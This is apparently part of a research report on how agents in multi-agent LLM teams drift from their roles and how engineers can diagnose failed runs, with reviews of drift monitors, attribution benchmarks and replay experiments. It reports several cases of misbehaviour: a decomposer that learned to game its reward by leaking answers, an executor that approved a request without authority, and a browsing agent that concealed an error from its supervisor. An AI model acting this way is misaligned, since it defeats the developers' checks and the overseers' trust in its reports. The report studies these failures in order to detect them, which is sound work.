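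The position of the shared record also affected the error. Xu first placed the record at the same positions as the receiver's own text. Moving it in front of that text cut the error to 5.0% for Qwen but only to 43.4% for Llama. However, the move made both models less likely to correctly identify which priority belonged to the partner.

The experiment tested only how two small models answered questions, and most agent teams exchange text, not caches. Still, it shows how a reported goal can change without persuasion or pressure. An observer who saw only the receiver's answer might conclude that its goal had changed, when the receiver had mixed up two records.

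### When the software drops the role

An agent can also lose its role because the software stops supplying it. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, traced this failure in Paul, a personal agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and talked to its user on Discord. Scheduled "heartbeat" messages prompted Paul to check whether anything needed attention. In February 2026, after a series of these messages, the user greeted the agent, which referred to Paul as someone else and denied that it could send Discord messages.

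Fraile Navarro first suspected that the repeated heartbeats had displaced the role, but replaying them with the role in place produced no failures in 46 attempts. The cause was in the software, which included Paul's role in the standing instructions when a session began but left it out whenever the session resumed. In a test session, those instructions shrank from 44,654 characters to 27,478 on the second turn, while the conversation history remained.

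When the experiment supplied the role only on the first turn, 37 of 40 sessions failed, compared with none of 20 when it supplied the role on every turn. A single heartbeat without the role made all ten sessions in that group fail, and restoring the role just before the user's message prevented the failure in ten of ten sessions. These results are strong evidence that the missing record caused the role loss, at least for this model and software.

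Conversation could sometimes make up for the missing record. The agent stayed in character in all 20 sessions where it had just had a rich exchange with a person instead of a heartbeat. Without such an exchange, it usually stopped being Paul because its instructions were missing. It then reverted to being Claude, a general assistant, probably because it had been trained to be Claude.

The user's objection, "I'm reading you on Discord, mate", restored normal conversation in 13 of the 37 failed sessions. One agent that did not recover dismissed the objection as "a conversation between [the user] and Paul — not for me". Even recovery could be superficial, as only 1 of 18 recovered agents answered as Paul when Fraile Navarro asked who was speaking, compared with 17 of 17 agents that had kept their role instructions. The scoring for this question changed after coders disagreed, but the original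 scoring gave a similar result (0 of 18 against 15 of 17).

### When training rewards leaving the role

Training can also teach an agent to leave its role while its instructions remain in place. In *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026) built a team of two models to answer multi-step questions. The decomposer had to split each question into smaller ones without answering them, and a much weaker solver had to answer those. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, and rewarded the decomposer only when the final answer was correct.

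The decomposer learned to put the answer into its sub-questions, where the solver could copy it. The share of sub-questions containing the correct answer rose from 14% to 60%. Because the team's accuracy also rose, from about 24% to 55%, a developer who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the team had improved.

To hold the decomposer to its job, the researchers measured how much its role instructions changed the probability of each possible next word or word fragment *v*:

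*u*(*v*) = log *p*(*v* | role instructions) − log *p*(*v* | neutral instructions)

They then penalized the model during training when this effect moved away from its original value. The share of sub-questions containing the answer stayed at 14%, but accuracy reached only about 30%. Averaged over three training runs, 86% of the improvement disappeared. That figure may overstate how much of the gain came from leaving the role, because the penalty could also have blocked some legitimate learning. In a separate comparison of penalty strengths, accuracy recovered to 35% at the strongest setting.

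The decomposer had its instructions and all the source passages, so missing information can't explain what it did. This is the closest of the cases here to a goal shift, but only with respect to the decomposer's own role. The team's overall objective was a correct answer, and the decomposer served that objective better than before. The developers lost the division of labour, which lets them use cheap solvers in parallel and check each step.

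### Checking messages before the team reads them

In *ATC*, Maliha, Pramanik and Jha (2026) treat role drift as a breach of contract. Each role's contract lists required and prohibited behaviours, and software checks every message against it before the message enters the shared conversation. The check does not depend on why an agent left its role.

The software converts each message into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the message does. Each role has its own region of the space of possible vectors, which the researchers build from a description of the role and examples of good behaviour. The drift score then combines four measurements:

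*E* = *D*out + *D*leak + 0.5 *D*ling + 0.75 *D*logic

*D*out measures how much of the message lies outside the agent's own region, and *D*leak how much lies inside the regions of other roles. *D*ling measures kinds of statement that the role does not allow, such as giving orders, and *D*logic counts broken rules. In a pilot study, turns that kept to the role scored 0.36 on average. Turns that broke it scored

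0.57 + 0.49 + 0.5 × 0.36 + 0.75 × 0.31 ≈ 1.47

Deviation and leakage were strongly correlated in the pilot (*r* = 0.76). Maliha and colleagues take this as evidence that agents move towards another agent's function and do not just wander from their own. But the geometry may partly explain the correlation. All the vectors have the same length, so a message with less of its vector inside its own role's region must have more outside it, and the other roles' regions occupy part of that space.

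The examples support the claim more directly. A retriever that should only have supplied evidence decided that a contract needed approval. An agent that should only have stored information recommended an option. An executor wrote, "I will update the shared memory to mark this request as approved", although it had no authority to do so.

When a message drifts from the agent's role, the software calculates the nearest version that fits the role and has a model rewrite the message to match. The researchers tested this on simulated company workflows with teams of twelve agents from at least five model families. A separate judge model measured the share of turns in which each agent kept to its role, which the researchers call role consistency.

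| Method | Role consistency | Drift score | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role instructions only | 67.4% | 0.41 | 59.2% |
| Role stated in every message | 72.6% | 0.35 | 62.9% |
| Fixed order of work | 78.2% | 0.29 | 66.8% |
| Checking and rewriting messages | 93.5% | 0.11 | 76.4% |

The lower drift score is weak evidence that the method works, because the method is designed to reduce that score. The rise in completed tasks is more convincing, but part of the rise could come from giving each message a second draft, since the experiment didn't test rewriting every message without reference to roles. Removing the measure of deviation from the agent's own role cut task completion to 68.2%, which suggests that the role information contributed.

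Stating the role in every message helped much less here than it seemed to in the echoing study. The studies measure different things, but the difference in results is plausible. A customer agent that states its role gets a simple reminder not to speak for the hotel, while an executor can state its role correctly and still approve a request it should have left to another agent.

### Lost state, goal shift or neither

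The last column of this table is an interpretation based on this report's definitions, since the sources do not classify role drift by state and goal.

| Kind of role drift | Role record | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| An agent resumes without its role instructions | Missing | Lost goal record |
| An agent mistakes its partner's part for its own | Intact | Lost state |
| Training rewards an agent for doing another's job | Intact | Goal shift, for the role only |
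| A customer falls back on assisting its partner | Intact | Undecided, but nearer to goal shift |
| Two agents copy each other's slips | Intact | Undecided |
| An agent exceeds its authority | Often unknown | Undecided |

Copying remains unclassified because it can spread either kind of error. A responder that imitates a client's advice-giving spreads a mistake about state if the client began because of a wrong label, but a change of aim if the client began because of its tendency to help. Researchers could separate copying from the other causes by inserting one out-of-role message into an otherwise correctly labelled conversation and measuring whether the partner's role changes.

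An agent can exceed its authority for different reasons, depending on the information it had. The executor that marked a request as approved may have wrongly treated the approval as already received, may never have received the rule against granting it, or may have had both the correct approval status and the rule and gone ahead anyway. Rewriting its message prevents the damage in all three cases, but also removes evidence of the error from the shared conversation. Finding the cause later therefore requires keeping the original message in a log, as Maliha and colleagues' software does.

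## Telling the two failures apart in a failed run

The executor's wrongful approval would look the same whatever its cause, and engineers face this difficulty with almost any failed run. A trace helps because it contains what the agents read, wrote and did, but even experts often disagree about where a run went wrong. Replaying the run with one thing changed gives stronger evidence.

### Why behaviour is not enough

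In the model *a* = *f*(*b*, *g*), an observer who sees only the action has one equation and two unknowns. Chalmers's thermostat shows how serious this is. Suppose the sensor reads *e* degrees too high, so that *b* = *s* + *e*. The thermostat turns on the heating when *b* is below *g*, which means when

*s* < *g* − *e*

A thermostat's behaviour depends only on *g* − *e*, the difference between its setting and its sensor reading. A thermostat set to 70 degrees with a sensor that reads 10 degrees too high heats any room below 60, and so does one set to 60 with an accurate sensor. Someone who only watched when the heat came on couldn't tell them apart. To find the fault, they would have to read the dial, or replace the sensor and see whether anything changed.

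The CSV export example has the same problem. The three versions had clear causes only because the example stipulated them. An engineer who sees just the coder's actions could explain each one in at least two ways:

| What the coder does | Explanation by belief | Explanation by goal |
|---|---|---|
| Saves a CSV export as reports.py | It doesn't know that the file has a new name | It knows, but would rather not touch a colleague's file |
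| Builds a PDF export | It thinks the user's spreadsheet program can open PDFs | Its note omitted "CSV", or it prefers a polished document |
| Restyles the page | It thinks a colleague has already added the export | It wants a better-looking page |

Some of these explanations are more likely than others, and further evidence can rule some out. For instance, if the coder had listed the directory just before saving, ignorance of the new name would be a poor explanation. But that evidence comes from what the coder read, not from the save itself.

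In a team, the trace may also contain several errors. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a run in which one agent plans badly, another acts reasonably on corrupted state, and a third exposes the defect when it finally checks the work. Blaming the last visible error would mistake the agent that revealed the problem for the one that caused it.

### Finding the agent and the step

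Most research on diagnosing failed runs is about finding which agent caused the failure and at which step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduced this task as automated failure attribution, along with Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. The correct answer for each run is the decisive error, the earliest step at which correcting the agent's action would have made the run succeed.

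Several later studies repeat the test with newer models or fuller traces. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested models such as Claude Opus 5 on Who&When, whose short runs average 9 steps and long runs 29. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built TraceElephant from 220 failed runs, including everything each agent received as well as what it wrote. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) used their TRAVERSE benchmark to test whether six models could find the first mistake in single-agent runs of up to 200 steps.

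| Benchmark and judge | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best method in 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, short runs, Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| Who&When, long runs, Opus 5 | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| TraceElephant, judge that searches the trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TRAVERSE, software tasks, best judge | – | 26.8% |
| TRAVERSE, computer-use tasks, best judge | – | 32.3% |

Models have clearly improved on Who&When since 2025, but they still miss the step in about half of the short runs and most of the long ones. The long-run percentages are consistent with a test of only 28 runs, in which each run would count for 3.6 percentage points. The TraceElephant judge also had the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, its accuracy in identifying the step fell from 30.3% to 26.1%.

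Part of the problem is that it is often debatable which step caused the failure. In TraceElephant, the annotators' first-round agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement in TRAVERSE was higher, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where it was. But *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that three experts differed on the failure step in up to about 60% of cases. One analyst might expect the agents to search the web first and fault the step where they wrote code, while another would accept either approach. The paper concludes that benchmarks with a single correct answer understate what models can do.

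*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) supports them with a review of 29 Who&When runs, which found the official label uncertain in 14. GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the clear cases and only 7% of the uncertain ones. In one uncertain case, a supervisor told a browsing agent to click on a control that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked on an unrelated one without reporting the problem. The supervisor was wrong about the page and the browsing agent hid that error, so naming only one of them would leave out part of the failure.

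Recording agents' inputs also helps. When Chen and colleagues hid these inputs from the judge, its accuracy at identifying the failed step fell from 30% to 19%. Inputs matter even more for distinguishing lost goal records from goal shift, because an agent's output seldom shows whether it received an instruction.

### What the location leaves out

Correctly locating the decisive error may not reveal its cause. If the orchestrator's note omits "CSV", the decisive error is the note, which points to a lost goal record. But if the coder saves to an old file name (a state failure) or restyles the page (a goal shift), the decisive error is the coder's edit in both cases.

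The definition of an error can also exclude lost state. Rahman and colleagues count a step as a mistake only if it was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time. By that rule, a coder that could not have known about the new file name made no mistake, even though its work failed. Chen and colleagues sometimes blame a later agent. If a tester should have caught an error and didn't, they treat the tester's step as decisive, which may do little to explain why the coder went wrong.

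Naming the type of mistake is harder than finding it. In the TRAVERSE study, two model judges agreed fairly well on a mistake's broad family (κ = 0.66) but poorly on its exact type (κ = 0.30). Judges assessing state drift in single agents had a similar problem. The failure modes in MAST are also correlated, which shows that one cause can lead to several labels.

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by causing the failures themselves. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the start of a successful run and then injecting an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark keeps only the injections that turned success into failure, so the cause is known. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the benchmark's single-agent runs because attribution on them is "nearly saturated".

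However, high scores on injected errors may be weak evidence that a method can find natural ones. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word-based classifier that reads each step separately. It found the error in all 311 runs from one system in *Who&When Pro* and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs from another, so the wording of the injected steps is enough to identify most of them. On another benchmark, the same kind of classifier found 65.7% of injected errors but only 20.0% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of injected errors and 54.5% of natural ones.

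When an agent has lost state, its mistaken command can look normal. If it saves to reports.py after another agent has renamed the file, a judge can recognize the error only by comparing the command with the earlier step in which the file was renamed. A benchmark that a judge can solve one step at a time doesn't test this comparison.

### Role, goal and evidence

He, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, propose labels that come closer to the distinction between state and goal. Their monitor, called RGE, follows a run as it happens and scores each step from 0 to 1 on three kinds of departure from the user's task. *Role* measures whether the agent exceeds its authority, *goal* whether it pursues another objective, and *evidence* whether its actions lack support in what it has observed. The monitor combines the scores *r*, *g* and *e* for each step and adds them up over time:

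*ut* = 0.34*r* + 0.33*g* + 0.33*e* + 0.25*φ*

*st* = 0.85*st−1* + *ut*

Here *φ* is an extra penalty that applies only when all three scores exceed 0.40. One trigger for an alarm is *s* rising above 0.65. As an invented example, suppose every restyling edit by the coder scores 0.1 for role, 0.7 for goal and 0.1 for evidence. Then *u* is about 0.30, *s* goes from 0.30 to 0.55 to 0.77, and the third edit sets off the alarm.

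The monitor detects departures well. With GPT-4o or Qwen3.5-9B reading the steps, its F1 score, which penalizes both misses and false alarms, was above 93% on drifting runs in all three domains tested. It is less clear whether its three scores separate different causes. Of the 24 drifting runs on desktop tasks, 15 involved the role and 9 the goal. The published figures for Qwen3.5-9B imply that the role score and the goal score, each used alone, caught 21 of the 24. The role score must therefore have caught at least 6 of the 9 goal cases, and the goal score at least 12 of the 15 role cases.

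There is limited evidence about how reliable the labels are. He and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mark where drift began in a sample of 21 traces. It chose the same step as the researchers in 63.2% of cases and came within one step in 84.2%, with an average error of 0.58 steps. These percentages fit 12 and 16 out of 19 traces, not 21. They also measure agreement between a model and the researchers, not between two people. He and colleagues report no agreement for the type of drift, because that label records which kind they had introduced.

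The researchers gave the agent, Claude Opus 4.6, a new directive partway through an otherwise normal run. The monitor did not see the directive. By the definitions used here, the agent's goal record changed and the agent followed the new one, though from the outside it appeared to change its goal on its own.

The evidence score would also miss the most typical case of state desynchronization. If a coder read reports.py an hour ago and hasn't seen that it has since changed, the coder's history still supports saving to the file. Perhaps for similar reasons, only 6 of the 81 drifting runs in the study were evidence failures, all in a clinical database.

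### Replaying the run under four conditions

Replacing the thermostat's sensor changes what it believes and leaves its setting alone. An engineer can do something similar to a team of agents by restoring a failed run to a point just before the suspected error and continuing it under different conditions. In the CSV example, the coder would receive one of four messages before its next step:

| Condition | What the coder receives | Success rate |
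|---|---|---|
| Neither | A neutral note of about the same length | *p*0 |
| State corrected | A current directory listing | *pS* |
| Goal restated | The user's original request | *pG* |
| Both | The listing and the request | *pSG* |

Each condition needs many replays, because the same agent may succeed once and fail the next time. The effects of the two repairs, and the interaction between them, are then

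state effect = *pS* − *p*0

goal effect = *pG* − *p*0

interaction = *pSG* − *pS* − *pG* + *p*0

The interaction is the combined effect of the two repairs minus the sum of their separate effects. The next table uses invented numbers to show how the results would look.

| Invented case | *p*0 | *pS* | *pG* | *pSG* | State effect | Goal effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old file name | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
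| Shortened note | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Old name and shortened note | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Each message does both jobs | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.65 |
| Restyling despite a complete note | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

In the first row, the interaction is 0.85 − 0.80 − 0.15 + 0.10 = 0. Knowing the new name fixes most runs, and restating the goal adds almost nothing.

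The third row shows why the "both" condition is necessary. An engineer who tried one repair at a time would conclude that neither mattered, but the coder needed both. Methods that look for a single decisive error have trouble with such cases. When no single correction repairs a run, *DCFA* (2026) selects the step whose correction reduces the failure most. Here it would choose between two corrections that each gain 0.05 and miss the 0.80 they gain together.

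A reminder can help whether the goal record was lost or the goal shifted, so a large goal effect alone cannot distinguish the two. The engineer also has to check what was in the coder's context before the replay. In the last row, neither message helps much and the note was complete, so a changed goal or a faulty step from belief to action becomes more likely.

### Why the unrepaired condition matters

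Replaying a failed run without changing anything is worthwhile because results vary a lot by chance. *Repair or Resample?* reran 54 successful runs three times each at temperature zero, the setting meant to make a model's output most repeatable. Of the 162 attempts, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 runs failed at least once. Starting again also fixed 6.9% of 536 failed runs within three attempts, more than asking the agents to reflect on their mistakes (4.3%) or adding a critic (3.7%).

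A rerun may succeed by luck without repairing the original failure. One task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. The rerun produced the accepted answer, 30%, with a note that the figure was based on general weather patterns because the system still couldn't find the records.

Small samples make this worse. Ma and colleagues replay each edited run three times and treat their diagnosis as confirmed if at least two replays succeed. If unedited replays succeeded 20% of the time, an edit that had no effect would still pass that test in about 10% of cases (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104). With 20 replays per condition, the 95% margins in the first invented row above would be about ±0.22 for the state effect and ±0.31 for the interaction, so even 20 replays would reveal only large effects.

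Existing replay experiments resemble the four-condition test but don't separate its two repairs. Ma and colleagues restored a run and edited the supervisor's plan or its instructions to another agent. The edits made 17.6% of the replays succeed on the Who&When tasks and 49.0% on a set of mathematics problems. But an edited instruction may clarify the aim, correct a detail or supply missing context, and a successful replay doesn't show which of these the agent needed.

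*Repair or Resample?* uses more specific repairs. Its software replays the recorded model and tool results up to the suspicious step, so the agents reach it with the same history. It then sends a message chosen by the type of symptom. For a broken constraint, the message is a request for an alternative that complies, which is close to restating the goal. For an unresolved error, it is a request to deal with that error first, which is closer to correcting the state. This repaired 20.2% of the failures in a single attempt, compared with 3.7% for replays from a random step with no such message. Each run received only the message that matched its symptom label. Sending both kinds of message to every run, separately and together, would have shown whether the labels identified the cause.

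### When one repair does the work of the other

A restated goal can include facts about the state. If the engineer writes "add a CSV export to report_views.py", the message gives the coder both the goal and the new file name, and the results will look like the fourth row of the invented table. Using the user's exact words avoids this, unless the user also mentioned the current file.

A correction can also act as a reminder. A coder with a shortened note can learn which format to use from "The file you need for the CSV export is now report_views.py". A plain directory listing is safer because it gives the new filename without mentioning the task. Any message may also make an agent stop and reconsider, so the "neither" condition needs a neutral note rather than no message.

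If the replay starts after the coder has made several wrong edits, those edits remain in its context, and Arike and colleagues found that agents tend to continue the pattern of their own earlier work. An earlier start avoids this but gives the run more time to go wrong in new ways. Since judges often pick the wrong step, it would be sensible to replay from two or three points and check that the effects agree.

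External conditions must also match those of the original run. In one replay in *Repair or Resample?*, Wikipedia's servers refused a request they had answered in the original run. With a team of agents, the tester must also choose which agent receives the restated request. Sending it to the orchestrator tests every handoff, because the orchestrator may shorten it again, while sending it to the coder tests only the last one.

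### Removing the plan and the link to objects separately

Arjmandi tested two supports of this kind by removing them one at a time. His agent plays ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. Language models propose goals, experiments and actions, but an ordinary program controls which claims the agent may treat as true. It accepts a claim only if the agent recorded a prediction before acting and the game's response then matched it.

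The first support keeps each active goal next to the objects it concerns, at a fixed place in the prompt. It guards against *binding drift*, in which the agent has the goal and the right object in its context but connects the goal to the wrong one. The second stores a plan outside the model, where the component that chooses actions consults it. It guards against *commitment drift*, in which the intention is missing from later contexts.

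Arjmandi's software scores a run by comparing each step with a reference plan. A step is a binding error if the agent takes the planned action on the wrong object, and abandonment if both the action and the object differ from the plan. If the agent has no stored plan, the software works out the plan that the full system would have made and uses it as the reference, without showing it to the agent.

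| Supports present | Binding error | Abandonment | Steps compared, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.00 | 0.00 | 96 |
| Stored plan only | 0.00 | 0.00 | 72 |
| Link to objects only | 0.00 | 1.00 | 394 |
| Neither | undefined | undefined | – |

Removing the plan therefore changed abandonment from never to always but did not affect binding. Removing the link to objects did not increase binding errors in this game or in a second one with more actions aimed at objects. Arjmandi's explanation is that the program, not the model, checks which object an action hits, so the error could not occur. The results show that the plan store matters in this system, but not that the two kinds of drift are independent. Showing independence would require each support to affect its own kind of error.

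In all four runs with neither support, the agent did not form the hypotheses needed to build even a reference plan. This fourth condition therefore could not show how the two supports interact.

The experiment is also small. Each of the first three conditions had three runs of one game, and one of the runs without a stored plan produced no score, so the figure of 1.00 comes from two runs. The agent completed no level in any of the project's 52 valid runs, so the results don't show whether following the plan would have helped it play.

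The scoring method accounts for some of the effect's size. An agent without the plan store can't see the plan that the software uses to judge it. It might pursue the same goal by a different and equally sensible route, and every step would still count as abandonment. With the plan store, ordinary code helps carry out the plan, which makes an abandonment score near zero easier to reach.

Deleting the plan is closest to a lost goal record, limited to the intermediate goals. The active goals apparently stayed in the prompt, since the link to objects displays them every turn, but the agent lost the text describing which step came next and what it was for. The deletion does not demonstrate a goal shift as defined here, because a goal shift requires an intact record. Arjmandi's definition of commitment drift, an intention that is absent from later contexts, also describes missing information.

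A third version of the agent, with the plan visible in the prompt but no code enforcing it, would give a clearer answer. If the agent still departed from the plan, that would be derailment, because it had the plan in front of it. If it followed the plan, the original result would be due to lost information.

### Reading beliefs and goals from activations

Another way to tell the two failures apart is to measure *b* directly, like reading the thermostat's sensor. Arghal and colleagues did this with their maze probe. Without it, moves that were wrong in the maze but right on the reconstructed map could have looked as if the agent had stopped pursuing the goal.

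Goals are harder to read than beliefs. Okcu and colleagues probed only the agent's beliefs and inferred its values from its choices. Knowing the beliefs separately makes the choices better evidence of the values, but the inference still depends on assumptions about how the agent turns beliefs and values into action. *Computation, Not Memory* also warns that a probe can find information the model doesn't use. A stricter test would be to change the decoded belief inside the network and observe whether the action changes to match. This would amount to the "state corrected" condition without any message.

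Both maze studies concern a single agent. Xu's experiment linked two models through their internal records, but it identified the receiver's goal by asking the receiver rather than reading its activations.

Zheng and colleagues apply probes to the model that judges a multi-agent run afterwards. They had small open models read failed runs from Who&When and trained a probe to identify the failing step from the judge's activations. On the long runs, Llama 3.2 3B named the right step at most 7.1% of the time when asked, while the probe found it 28.6% of the time. They then strengthened the connection between the parts of the network that attend to the failing step and the parts that produce the answer, which raised the model's own accuracy to 25.0%.

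These figures suggest that a judge can represent more about a failure than appears in its answer. The comparison favours the probe, though, because it learned from labelled examples and the prompted model did not. In Xu and Gao's audit, a probe on another model found 77.8% of injected errors but only 30.9% of natural ones, fewer than GPT-4.1 found by reading. A judge's activations also reflect its own interpretation of the run, which may be mistaken, and don't record what the agents believed or wanted.

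For a team, it would be more useful to measure the agents' activations at the same moment. In the CSV example, a probe could estimate which file name the coder and the tidying agent were each using. If the names differed before the coder saved its work, that would be direct evidence of desynchronization. If they matched, an outdated name could not explain the failure. This method requires access to the agents' activations, which is possible with open models but usually not with commercial models accessed over the internet.
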